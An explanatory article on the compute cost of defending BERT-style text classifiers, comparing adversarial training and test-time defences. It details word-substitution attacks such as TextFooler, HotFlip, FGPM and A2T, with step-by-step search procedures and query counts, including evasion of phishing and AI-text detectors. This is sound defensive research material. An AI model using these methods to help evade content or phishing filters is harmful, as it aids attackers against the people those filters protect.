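# The cost of adversarial training and test-time defences for language models

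## What has to be paid for when a text classifier is defended?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as phishing and legitimate emails or positive and negative film reviews. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and small changes of wording can make them err. This matters in practice when the writer of a text gains from the error. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) covers one such case, phishing emails reworded to get past a filter. All defences take computing time, some of it before or during training and some each time the finished classifier handles a text. Testing whether a defence works also takes computing time, often a lot.

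### A review that changes its label

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) describes an attack on a classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier labelled the review "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive, but labelled it negative after the attack replaced "film" with "movie" and "many" with "enough".

An adversarial example is an input changed so that the model's answer becomes wrong, although the meaning stays the same for a human reader. A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier errs. The attacker usually needs no access to the inside of the model and can simply submit a text, read the score for each label, and try other words. This trial and error is known as attack search.

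"Enough" is weaker than "many", and attacks often make such loose substitutions. TextFooler, an older attack, turned the same review into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, human judges labelled original and altered film reviews, and the two sets of labels agreed 92% of the time. But *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found in surveys that texts from TextFooler and another leading attack often failed to keep the original meaning. Some of the errors that attacks provoke are therefore not clearly errors. The effect is still far too large for this to explain it all. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words. More recently, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers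 to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) still reported a drop from 84% to 20% for BERT on short reviews.

### What a pass through the model costs

Google released BERT in 2018, after training it on a large body of text to fill in missing words. To make a classifier, a developer fine-tunes it by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on labelled examples, such as the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB, a standard film-review dataset. The base version has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

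Classifying a text takes one forward pass. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers and sends the vectors through the layers. The output layer produces a score for each label, and the program picks the label with the highest score. Training adds a backward pass. The program computes a loss, which is large when the correct label got a low score, then works back through the layers to find how the loss depends on each parameter. It then shifts each parameter slightly to lower the loss.

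A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives this for a layer with n parameters. The forward pass takes 2n arithmetic operations per token. The backward pass takes 4n because it computes two gradients, each requiring 2n operations, one for the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs, and one for the layer's own parameters. A training step therefore takes 6n operations per token, or about three forward passes. The 2:1 ratio of backward to forward computation is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI, a research group, puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, depending on layer type, batch size and network depth.

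By the rule, BERT needs about 220 million operations per token for a forward pass. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so at one token per word, classifying it takes about 47 billion operations and training on it once takes about 140 billion.

### Adversarial training and what resembles it

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the training texts as they stand. In adversarial training the loss has to be small on the worst permitted version of each text. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated this aim for images as a min-max problem. In notation adapted to text it is

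$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here x is a text with correct label y, drawn from the data D; θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss. S(x) is the set of altered versions of x available to the attacker, for instance every text made by swapping up to a tenth of the words for near-synonyms. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the version x′ with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses θ to keep the average loss on these highest-loss versions low.

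The extra computation goes into the inner problem. Every update changes θ, so the previous worst case may now be harmless and the program has to search for a new one. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) reports that when the attack has to use real words, finding a single adversarial example can take up to tens of thousands of forward passes, compared with about three for an ordinary training step. An embedding-space attack avoids this search by using gradients to shift the word vectors in a harmful direction. The shifted vectors need not correspond to any real word. FreeLB, a widely used training method, uses this kind of attack.

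Researchers use the term "adversarial training" loosely. Jin and colleagues used it for collecting altered training texts that had fooled an already trained BERT, adding them to the training set and training BERT again. Accuracy under a new TextFooler attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Their method is better called adversarial data augmentation, because they searched for attacks only once, against a fixed model. Yoo and Qi use adversarial training proper, generating new attacks against the current model before each adversarial epoch (one run through the training data), which means repeating the search each time.

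A test-time defence does its extra work after training, on each query, or input to the deployed model. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that flags altered texts. Purification rewrites or denoises an input before the model classifies it. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the input, then takes a vote or averages the scores.

Sometimes either training or test-time cleaning can provide the same protection. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) tests a detector of AI-written text against an attack that replaces letters with look-alike characters. A detector trained on cleaned-up text, with no cleaning of incoming documents, caught 11% of the attacked documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Training on raw text, which already contains odd characters, raised the figure to 86%. Cleaning each incoming document raised it to 97%. Character tricks are an easy case, though, because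 a fixed rule can undo them. That isn't possible when an attack replaces whole words, such as "many" with "enough".

### Four bills

Preprocessing, P, is one-off work done before training or deployment, such as training a separate detector or building a table of synonyms. Yoo and Qi compute the nearest neighbours of words once and store them, which makes every later attack faster. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, object to defences that depend on a synonym table, because the defender may not know which synonyms the attacker will use.

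The training cost, T, covers everything from the first update to the last, including any attacks the program generates. Researchers often report it as a cost multiple, which is the cost of training the defended model divided by the cost of training the same model undefended on the same hardware. Wang and Lin trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. PGD, an embedding-space method, had a cost multiple of 6.3 in their runs.

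The third requirement is the time per query, q, which includes the classifier's own forward pass. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, timed BERT on the IMDB test set. Undefended, it took 75 seconds, or 3 milliseconds per review, assuming the usual 25,000 reviews. With SAFER, a form of randomised smoothing that swaps in synonyms at random, it took 1,772 seconds, or 71 milliseconds per review.

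Over N queries, a model that its owner trains once costs

$$C(N) = P + T + N\cdot q$$

All the terms have to be in the same unit and refer to the same hardware. At a thousand queries, the last term is 3 seconds for plain BERT and 71 seconds for SAFER, a difference hardly anyone would care about. At a million, it is 50 minutes for BERT and nearly 20 hours for SAFER. A defence with a large T and a small q therefore compares better with others as traffic grows. The break-even volume of two defences is the number of queries at which their totals are equal. Monthly retraining adds T again each month, so the defence with the larger T needs more queries to break even.

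The fourth item is evaluation, which is outside C(N) because it depends on the number of test texts and attacks, not on traffic. An ordinary network's parameters don't reveal how robust it is, so evaluators have to attack it, and a defence that slows the model down also slows the attack. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked 1,000 test texts for each defence. On IMDB, TextFooler needed an average of 488 model calls (queries that an attack sends to the model) per review against undefended BERT, or about half a million forward passes in total. Against SAFER it needed 1,702 calls per review, and each call took 16 forward passes because the defence classified 16 altered copies. That makes about 27 million forward passes, 56 times as many, to produce a single reported figure. Wang and Lin argue for attacking whole test sets instead of samples. This is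 feasible for the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, but on IMDB it would multiply the number of forward passes by another 25.

### Seconds, operations and calls

The owner of the machine pays for wall-clock time, but this changes with the hardware, the software and the number of texts processed together. Operation counts depend on the model's size and the number of passes, and they are the same on every machine. They do not determine speed by themselves, since a chip also spends time moving data. A hardware index that Epoch AI published in November 2026 therefore covers memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Model calls are the simplest unit and the most common one in papers on attacks, where they are usually called "queries".

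In principle, one can convert between the three. Multiplying calls by the operations per pass gives the total number of operations, and dividing that by the speed the hardware achieves gives seconds. In practice, the conversion can be badly wrong. Singh and colleagues compared their own attack, GAversary, with BAE on short film reviews. Against a small convolutional network, GAversary made 92 calls per review and BAE only 59, yet GAversary finished the whole run in 66 seconds and BAE took 666. The likely reason is that BAE runs its own BERT model to propose replacement words, and a count of calls to the target leaves that work out. With BERT as the target, each call took longer and GAversary made twice as many, so the two attacks took almost the same time, 1,547 seconds for GAversary and 1,484 for BAE.

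Time per query can also mean either latency, which is how long one user waits for an answer, or machine time, which is the inverse of throughput, the number of queries the machine handles per second. In C(N), q is machine time. The 75 seconds for 25,000 reviews amount to a throughput of 333 reviews a second, or 3 milliseconds of machine time per review. A single review may have taken longer to come back, because graphics processors work on batches. At that throughput a batch of 32 takes about 96 milliseconds, and every review in it waits that long. With smoothing, sixteen copies of one query fit into a single batch, so the user may barely notice them on an idle machine, but on a busy one the number of users served can fall by a factor of 16.

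### What the money buys

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change the answer. In tests by Li and colleagues, undefended BERT labelled about 920 of every 1,000 IMDB reviews correctly. The TextFooler attack changed the answer on about 817 of these, leaving 103 correct, so accuracy under attack was 10.3%. The attack success rate is 817 divided by 920, or 89%.

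The results of Hoang and colleagues for BERT on IMDB show why cost and accuracy belong side by side:

| Defence | Time for the test set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 s | 92.1% | 11.9% |
| FreeLB (embedding-space training) | 75 s | 92.3% | 28.9% |
| SAFER (randomised smoothing) | 1,772 s | 92.1% | 50.5% |

SAFER looks like the obvious choice for accuracy, but the time it takes looks unreasonable. FreeLB gains 17 points and adds no time per query, because its extra computation happens during training. Longer training does not guarantee a large improvement, however. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, PGD training took 6.3 times as long but raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler only from 7.8% to 8.8%.

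Accuracy under attack is always measured against a particular attack, and a defence can raise it just by disrupting that attack's search method. Li and colleagues ran SAFER on news stories in two ways. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the scores of the altered copies and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. The votes were often nearly unanimous, so small changes of wording no longer moved the scores that TextFooler uses to guide its search. Li and colleagues say the comparison may be unfair because good attacks on voting are lacking. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a fairer test. The same doubt applies to AdvFooler, Hoang and colleagues' own defence, which had the best trade-off between time and accuracy in the IMDB timings. It adds random noise inside the model, took 77 seconds and reached 49.1% under TextFooler, almost level with SAFER.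 Hoang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who repeats each call and averages out the noise.

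## Why does searching for adversarial text dominate training cost, and how far can it be cut?

Researchers first used adversarial training on images, where finding an input that fools the model takes fairly little compute. An image is a grid of numbers, and changing a pixel's brightness from 120 to 122 leaves a valid image that looks the same. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to all the pixels increases the loss most. The training program takes a small step in that direction, computes the gradient again and repeats. Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so adding ten of them makes training take roughly eleven times as much compute.

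An attack cannot change a word by a small amount. It can shift the vector for "film" along the gradient, but the new point usually lies between words. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) note in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* that such a point is hard to turn back into a valid word. The nearest word may be "film" again, or a word that means something else. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) points out that two texts can mean the same thing and still have quite different features. An attack that has to produce real words therefore picks them from a list of permitted substitutes.

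The number of possible picks is enormous. If each of n words has k substitutes, every position offers k + 1 choices, counting the original word, and the text has

$$(k+1)^n$$

versions, one of which is the original. With 20 substitutes per word, the seven-word review "This film offers many delights and surprises" has 1.8 billion versions. A review of 200 words has about 10²⁶⁴. Limiting the number of changes doesn't help much, because even if the attack may change only 20 of the 200 words, about 10⁵³ versions remain. Every word-substitution attack therefore tries a tiny fraction of the possibilities and can miss an adversarial example that exists.

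### A greedy attack, step by step

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris et al., 2020) divides an attack into four parts. The goal function defines success, usually a wrong label. The transformation generates changes, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym. The constraints rule out changes that alter the meaning or break the grammar. The search algorithm selects which of the remaining texts to try next. The transformation and constraints together define the search space, the set of texts the attack may consider.

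TextFooler uses a greedy search, meaning that it settles one word at a time and doesn't go back. It works roughly like this:

1. Delete each word in turn, classify the shortened text, and note how far the score of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. The table is "counter-fitted", which means that its makers adjusted the vectors to stop antonyms such as "good" and "bad" from counting as neighbours.
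3. Drop the neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and run the whole text through a sentence encoder, a separate neural network that turns a text into one vector. Drop the candidate if the new vector is too far from the original text's vector.
5. Classify the texts that are left. If one of them gets a wrong label, stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's score the most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

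The count of model calls includes steps 1 and 5, which use the classifier under attack, but not the passes in step 4, which uses a different network.

In an illustrative example with round numbers, attacking a 200-word review takes 600 forward passes. Ranking the words takes 200, and trying 20 candidates for each of 20 words takes another 400. An ordinary training step on the same review takes as much compute as three forward passes, so the compute used for one attack would be enough for 200 training steps. For BERT, the attack takes about 26 trillion operations and the training step takes 130 billion.

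### When does the search outweigh the training?

The same arithmetic works for a whole training run. Suppose the training set has m texts. An ordinary epoch costs 3m forward passes. If the program attacks a share γ of the texts and each attack takes Q calls, the attacks cost γmQ forward passes. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\gamma m Q}{3m} = \frac{\gamma Q}{3}$$

The program also has to train on the altered texts. If it adds them to the originals, an adversarial epoch takes 1 + γ + γQ/3 times as much compute as an ordinary one, where γ is the fraction of texts attacked and Q is the number of model calls per attack. The search term, γQ/3, dominates when γQ is well above 3. At 600 calls per attack, it is 200 if every text is attacked and 40 if a fifth are. With a fifth attacked, the search takes as much compute as an ordinary epoch at only 15 calls per attacked text, and deletion ranking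 alone uses more than that on a 20-word sentence.

Lowering γ is the simplest way to save compute, and it may not reduce robustness. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi trained BERT on IMDB with values of γ from 0 to 1. The model trained with γ at 0.2 resisted attacks better than the others, including the one with γ at 1, which was trained on five times as many adversarial examples. They conclude that robustness isn't very sensitive to γ, so a small value is enough.

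The rule leaves out a good deal:

- It ignores the sentence encoder and any other network that the attack runs besides the classifier.
- It treats all forward passes as equal. A pass during an attack needs less memory than one during training, because the program doesn't have to keep intermediate results for a backward pass, so larger batches fit on the chip. On the other hand, a greedy search can't start on the next word before it has finished with the current one, which limits how much it can batch.
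- It takes Q as constant. An attack that stops at its first success makes few calls against a weak model and more against a robust one, so the search tends to get more expensive as the training works.

Failed attacks also lengthen the search. Yoo and Qi define γ as the share of the training set for which to produce adversarial examples, and when an attack fails, their program skips that text and tries another. The share of texts attacked can therefore be several times γ. Their attack fooled a normally trained BERT on 42.9% of IMDB test reviews. At that rate, the program has to attack 47% of the training set to collect examples for 20% of it. After adversarial training, the attack succeeded on 12.7% of test reviews. At that rate, the program would go through the entire training set and still fall short of 20%.

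### Which search method gets the most from its calls?

By 2020 researchers had proposed many search algorithms, but it was hard to tell which was best. A new algorithm often came with a new search space, and a looser space makes any algorithm look good. Yoo and colleagues cite the TextFooler paper, which compared its attack with an earlier genetic attack even though the two used different networks to filter out bad substitutions. To avoid this problem, they ran several algorithms in identical search spaces, against BERT and against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

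The table gives their results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with substitute words drawn from counter-fitted word vectors. The last column applies the γQ/3 rule with γ = 0.2.

| Search method | Attack success | Calls per successful attack | Search cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 4 |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% | 55 | 4 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 13 |
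| Full greedy search | 39.5% | 810 | 54 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 340 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 370 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 1,352 |

Full greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best change, and then goes through all the words again. The computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Beam search does the same but carries the eight best texts forward instead of one. A search that ranks the words once avoids the repeated rounds, so its computation grows in proportion to length. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm each keep a population of 60 altered texts, which they change and recombine over up to 20 rounds.

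Particle swarm fools BERT 13.5 percentage points more often than deletion ranking, but it makes over 100 times as many calls to the model. That may be worthwhile for testing a finished model, but it is far too many calls for training. The averages in the table cover only successful attacks, and a failed attack usually runs until it has exhausted its options, so the true average number of calls is higher.

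The best method depends on the length of the text. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, full greedy search needed 7 calls per success, while deletion ranking needed 22. With so few words, ranking them takes more calls than it saves. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranking for anything longer.

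The search space mattered more than the algorithm. Using substitutes from HowNet, a lexical database, raised the share of Yelp reviews on which deletion ranking fooled BERT from 33.7% to 91.9%, with about twice as many calls. Gradient ranking reached only 77.6% with HowNet, so it isn't always as good as deletion. When a paper reports a faster or stronger attack without keeping the search space the same, the improvement may come only from a looser definition of a synonym.

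They also measured success with a limited number of calls. On reviews, the ranking methods did well within the first few hundred calls, and the slower methods overtook them later. This favours ranking for adversarial training, where the program can stop each attack early.

### Estimating a change instead of trying it

Most model calls in a greedy attack measure how much the loss would rise if one word replaced another. A gradient can estimate this for many replacements at once.

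Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, did this for a classifier that reads letters. The program represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of that letter in the alphabet. Swapping the letter a for b moves the 1 from a's position to b's. The gradient of the loss has an entry for every position, including those that hold a zero. The estimated effect of the swap is the difference between two of these entries:

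$$L(x_{a\to b}) - L(x) \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 13,800 single swaps, and testing each one takes a separate call to the model. HotFlip estimates how every swap would change the loss using one forward and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly from one letter to the other, which holds for tiny changes but may be quite inaccurate for a whole letter. When attacking a finished model, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after each swap and continue the search from several promising texts.

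To save computation during adversarial training, the program computed the gradient only once per text and made all the best swaps together, changing 20% of the characters. This attack takes about as much computation as one training step. If the program attacks every text and trains on both the original and the altered version, the whole run takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, because each text requires the equivalent of one step for the attack and two for training.

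Training on HotFlip's adversarial examples made the model harder to fool, but most attacks still worked. On AG's News, a set of news stories in four categories, HotFlip's success rate fell from 98.2% to 69.3%, compared with 95.6% after training with random character changes and 87.4% after training with noise on the character vectors. HotFlip training also slightly reduced errors on unaltered stories, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the remaining weakness to training the model on the one-shot version of the attack but testing it with the full search.

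Changing words is harder than changing letters, because a reader can usually make out a misspelled word, but a new word may change the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues let HotFlip replace words under strict rules on similarity and part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a classifier on 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Ranking the candidates by gradient takes little compute, but it doesn't produce more acceptable ones.

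Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, applied the idea to synonyms. Their attack, FGPM, collects the neighbours of each word within a fixed distance in counter-fitted vectors. It then scores each neighbour ŵ of a word w as

$$(\hat{w} - w)\cdot \nabla_{w} L$$

FGPM scores each substitute by taking the dot product of the step from the old word to the new one and the gradient at the old word. A high score means that the substitute lies far along the direction in which the loss rises. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and that the gradient at "many" is (0.4, −0.2). If the step to "enough" is (0.5, −0.5), its score is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. If the step to "several" is (0.1, 0.3), its score is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so FGPM would choose "enough". This is mathematically the same as HotFlip's estimate, written in terms of word vectors.

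FGPM makes the highest-scoring substitution in the whole text, computes a new gradient, and repeats until the label changes or it has replaced a quarter of the words. Like full greedy search, it considers every substitute for every word in each round, but a round takes only about three forward passes. Full greedy search needs 4,000 per round for a 200-word text with 20 substitutes per word. Twenty substitutions with FGPM take about 60 passes, a tenth of the 600 calls in the worked example.

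### A timing table with a puzzle in it

Wang and colleagues timed FGPM, GSA, PWWS and IGA on 200 texts per dataset. The targets were LSTMs and a small convolutional network (CNN), which processes all positions of a text in parallel. GSA is a greedy search that tests each synonym with a model call. PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, ranks words by combining the effect of the best synonym with the effect of hiding the word. IGA is a genetic search.

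| Attack | AG's News, CNN | AG's News, LSTM | Yahoo! Answers, CNN | Yahoo! Answers, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGPM | 8 s | 29 s | 26 s | 193 s |
| GSA | 276 s | 643 s | 1,257 s | 2,234 s |
| PWWS | 122 s | 28,203 s | 643 s | 98,141 s |
| IGA | 965 s | 47,142 s | 893 s | 132,044 s |

On the Yahoo LSTM, FGPM took about one second per text, GSA 11 seconds and PWWS more than eight minutes. FGPM cut the LSTM's accuracy from 72.5% to 17.0%, which was more damaging than GSA (19.5%) but less so than PWWS (12.5%) and IGA (5.5%). Using a gradient doesn't guarantee speed. An older gradient attack that Wang and colleagues timed picked its substitutes less well, and needed so many more rounds that it took 9,719 seconds on the same LSTM, longer than GSA.

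The PWWS figures are odd because it took 122 seconds on the AG's News CNN and 28,203 seconds on the LSTM, 231 times as long. The number of model calls can't explain this. The algorithm Ren and colleagues describe calls the model once for each word, to measure the effect of hiding it, and once for each synonym. These counts depend only on the text and the synonym list, so they are the same for any model. In the final stage, PWWS substitutes words one after another until the label changes. The number of calls in this stage depends on the model, but it is at most one per word. The total number of calls for any two models therefore differs by less than a factor of two.

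Slower model calls don't explain a hundredfold slowdown, even though an LSTM has to finish each word before it starts on the next. GSA's running time also comes from model calls, and it took only 2.3 times as long on the LSTM as on the CNN. FGPM took 3.6 times as long.

The remaining explanation is a difference in how the programs ran. The code for PWWS and IGA may have sent texts to the LSTM one by one while GSA's code sent them in batches, or some runs may have used a different machine. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues report neither the hardware nor the number of calls. In any case, FGPM's 500-fold lead over PWWS on the Yahoo LSTM is probably not due to the algorithms themselves. On the CNN, where the timings look more trustworthy, FGPM was 15 to 25 times as fast as PWWS and 35 to 48 times as fast as GSA.

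### Where A2T saves its time

FGPM's timings come from fairly small networks. Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to be fast enough for adversarial training of BERT and RoBERTa. A2T is a simplified version of TextFooler. It still searches greedily and tests candidates by running the model, but several parts of the search take less compute.

A2T's largest change is to rank words by the size of the loss gradient at each word vector, instead of deleting each word in turn. This takes one forward and one backward pass whatever the length of the text, so in the worked example it replaces 200 calls with the equivalent of about three. The 400 calls for trying candidates remain, but A2T limits them by considering only the 20 nearest neighbours of each word, which it looks up in a stored table, and by changing at most 10% of the words. During training it also stops searching a text after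 200 calls, as Yoo and Qi specify in their appendix. With 20 candidates per word, that is enough to try replacements for about ten words.

Capping Q at 200 also limits the compute used for the search. With γ at 0.2, γQ/3 is at most about 13, assuming the program attacks only a fifth of the texts. If failures force it to attack all of them, the limit rises to about 67.

TextFooler's sentence encoder, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, takes up to 9 gigabytes of graphics memory. A2T also replaces this encoder, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that needs about a tenth as much memory. The saving matters because a large encoder may not fit on one chip alongside a BERT model in training. Adversarial training for images usually creates new adversarial examples for every batch. Yoo and Qi found this impractical for text, so they create examples only once per epoch, and the examples are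 somewhat out of date by the end of it.

Yoo and Qi timed three versions of the attack on 1,000 IMDB texts:

| Attack | Time | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 s | 17.3 s |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 s | 8.8 s |
| A2T | 5,988 s | 6.0 s |

Gradient ranking halved the time. The last row is harder to interpret because Yoo and Qi also credit A2T's speed to its smaller encoder, but A2T has its own limits on similarity and the number of changed words, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from the encoder's.

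The times come from attacking a finished BERT, so they give only a rough projection of the cost during training. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews for one ordinary epoch and three adversarial ones. At the measured speed, A2T would take 6.7 hours to attack 4,000 reviews before each adversarial epoch, or 20 hours in total, compared with 58 hours for TextFooler. The 200-call cap should lower both totals, and failed attacks should raise them. A2T may not always be the faster attack, since at least one later comparison found it slower than TextFooler.

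Most of the reduction comes from a few crude decisions. Attacking only a fifth of the texts cuts the search by up to a factor of five, and the cap of 200 calls cuts the 600 in the worked example by two thirds. The two refinements in the timing table together cut the time by a factor of 2.9.

### What does training on a cheap attack buy?

Training with an attack that takes little compute is useful only if the model also learns to resist attacks that take more. To test this, Yoo and Qi attacked their models with TextFooler, which could make up to 5,000 calls per text. The table shows how often the attacks fooled BERT before and after A2T training. MR is a set of short film reviews.

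| Dataset | TextFooler, normal training | TextFooler, A2T training | A2T attack, normal training | A2T attack, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 66.0% | 42.9% | 12.7% |
| MR | 91.6% | 90.6% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| Yelp | 55.9% | 57.9% | 25.4% | 11.5% |
| SNLI | 97.5% | 92.2% | 53.3% | 15.6% |

The models became much better at resisting the attack they had trained against, but only the IMDB model improved a lot against TextFooler. Its accuracy under that attack rose from roughly 14% to 32%, calculated from the attack's success rates and the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews, which rose slightly from 94.0% to 94.5%. Other attacks also worked less often on the IMDB model. The success rate of PWWS fell from 87.5% to 70.9%, and that of particle swarm from 43.8% to 16.5%. The same kind of training improved resistance to TextFooler by one percentage point on MR and slightly reduced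 it on Yelp.

Yoo and Qi don't explain the difference. For MR, the limit on changes is a plausible cause. Its reviews are about 20 words long, so A2T can change only two words, while TextFooler isn't bound by this limit. The model therefore trains on much milder attacks than it faces in the test. The limit can't fully explain the difference, though, because Yelp reviews are long and the training didn't help there either.

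Measured robustness also depends on the test, and old adversarial examples are a weak one because an attacker can always search again. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 IMDB texts that TextFooler had used to fool the normal model, and their A2T-trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler ran a new search against the A2T-trained model, it succeeded 66% of the time.

Some of the benefit doesn't require an attack search. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on IMDB reviews that had been machine-translated into German and back, which cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 42.9% to 33.1%. SSMBA, another standard way of generating extra training texts, cut it to 29.5%. The search accounts for the further drop to 12.7%. On MR, SSMBA didn't help at all and back-translation helped only a little.

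The source of the substitutes also mattered. In a variant called A2T-MLM, a BERT language model proposes words that fit the context. Training on these raised TextFooler's success rate against the IMDB model slightly, to 88.2%, and lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews to 93.1%. Yoo and Qi suspect that the language model often proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, so the classifier trains on wrong labels. RoBERTa's results don't fit this explanation neatly, because on IMDB it gained more robustness against TextFooler from A2T-MLM than from A2T.

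Wang and colleagues report much larger gains from FGPM, which they used to attack every training text afresh as the model learned. On AG's News, their LSTM's accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 30.0% to 84.0%. Adding a penalty for giving the original and altered text different scores raised it to 88.0%, and accuracy on the full unaltered test set fell only from 92.6% to 92.0%.

These figures don't show that FGPM is a better training attack than A2T, because the networks, datasets and permitted synonyms all differ, and Wang and colleagues tested only 200 texts per dataset. The results with the penalty are also suspiciously uniform, with GSA, PWWS, IGA and FGPM all leaving the LSTM at exactly 88.0%. The penalty may have flattened the scores that guide these attacks, which would make the model look more robust than it is. Checking this would require an adaptive attack.

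### Faster searches since 2021

The results above date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers have since looked for searches that need less computation. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, worked on the ranking step for attackers who can see a model's scores but not its gradients. They started from BinarySelect, which removes half of the text at a time, keeps the half that has more effect on the classifier's output, and repeats until one word is left. It finds an important word in a 200-word text in about 15 calls instead of 200.

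On long IMDB reviews, BinarySelect needed 484 calls per successful attack against DistilBERT, compared with 425 for deletion ranking. Deletion ranking makes about 200 calls once to rank all the words, whereas BinarySelect has to start a new search whenever one substitution isn't enough. Belde and colleagues combined the two by finding the most important sentence first and then ranking the words inside it, which took 362 calls.

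The paper reports a headline saving of 25.82%, giving a drop from 484 calls to 362 as its example. Compared with deletion ranking, the more common method, the saving is 15%. On Llama 3, a much larger language model, the best variant needed 415 calls instead of 430. These savings are useful for testing a model but hardly reduce the compute needed for training. With γ at 0.2, going from 425 calls to 362 lowers γQ/3 from 28 to 24. A trainer also has access to the gradients and can use them to rank the words with about as much compute as three calls.

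Other recent attacks also work without access to a model's internals. *PivotAttack* (2026) targets classifiers that return only a label. It picks a small set of pivotal words and replaces each with the neighbour that keeps the text most similar to the original. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which applies adversarial training to detectors of machine-written text, describes ABP, an attack that ranks words using prior knowledge. One version makes no model calls. Ranking words this way could reduce model calls during training, but testing substitutes would often still require them.

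The number of calls an attack needs also varies with the data. In *WADBERT* (2026), which describes a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests, A2T-MLM needed an average of 7 calls per request on one dataset and 57 on another. With γ at 0.2, the search would take half as much compute as ordinary training on the first and nearly four times as much on the second. TextFooler needed more calls than BAE on one dataset and fewer on the other. A ratio of search compute to training compute measured on film reviews may therefore be badly wrong for another kind of text.

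None of this recent work makes exhaustive search practical, and some researchers avoid searching for words during training altogether. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, from August 2026, calls exhaustive computation of attacks inside the training loop intractable. The paper instead shifts the features of a text directly, within fixed limits, which is effectively an embedding-space attack.

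## What is saved by generating attacks once, before training?

A developer can also take the search out of the training loop and run it once, beforehand. This is adversarial data augmentation, and it has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, then leave its parameters alone.
2. Attack the training texts, or a sample of them, with this fixed model as the target.
3. Store the altered texts, each with the label of its original.
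4. Train a new classifier on the originals and the stored texts together.

Let E be the number of epochs, with γ and Q as before. Relative to one ordinary training run, the whole procedure costs

$$1 + (1+\gamma) + \frac{\gamma Q}{3E}$$

The leading 1 is the compute for training the model under attack, 1 + γ is for training on the larger set, and the last term is for the search. Running a new search in every epoch takes 1 + γ + γQ/3. Storing the attacks therefore divides the search term by the number of epochs but adds one ordinary training run, which is unnecessary if the developer already has an undefended model.

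The saving from generating attacks once is limited by the number of training epochs, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for only a few. With three epochs, a fifth of the texts attacked and 600 calls per attack, the cost multiple falls from 41 to 15.5, and most of the remaining cost is search. The real saving can be somewhat larger, because searches get longer as a model learns to resist attacks, and searching against a fixed model avoids this.

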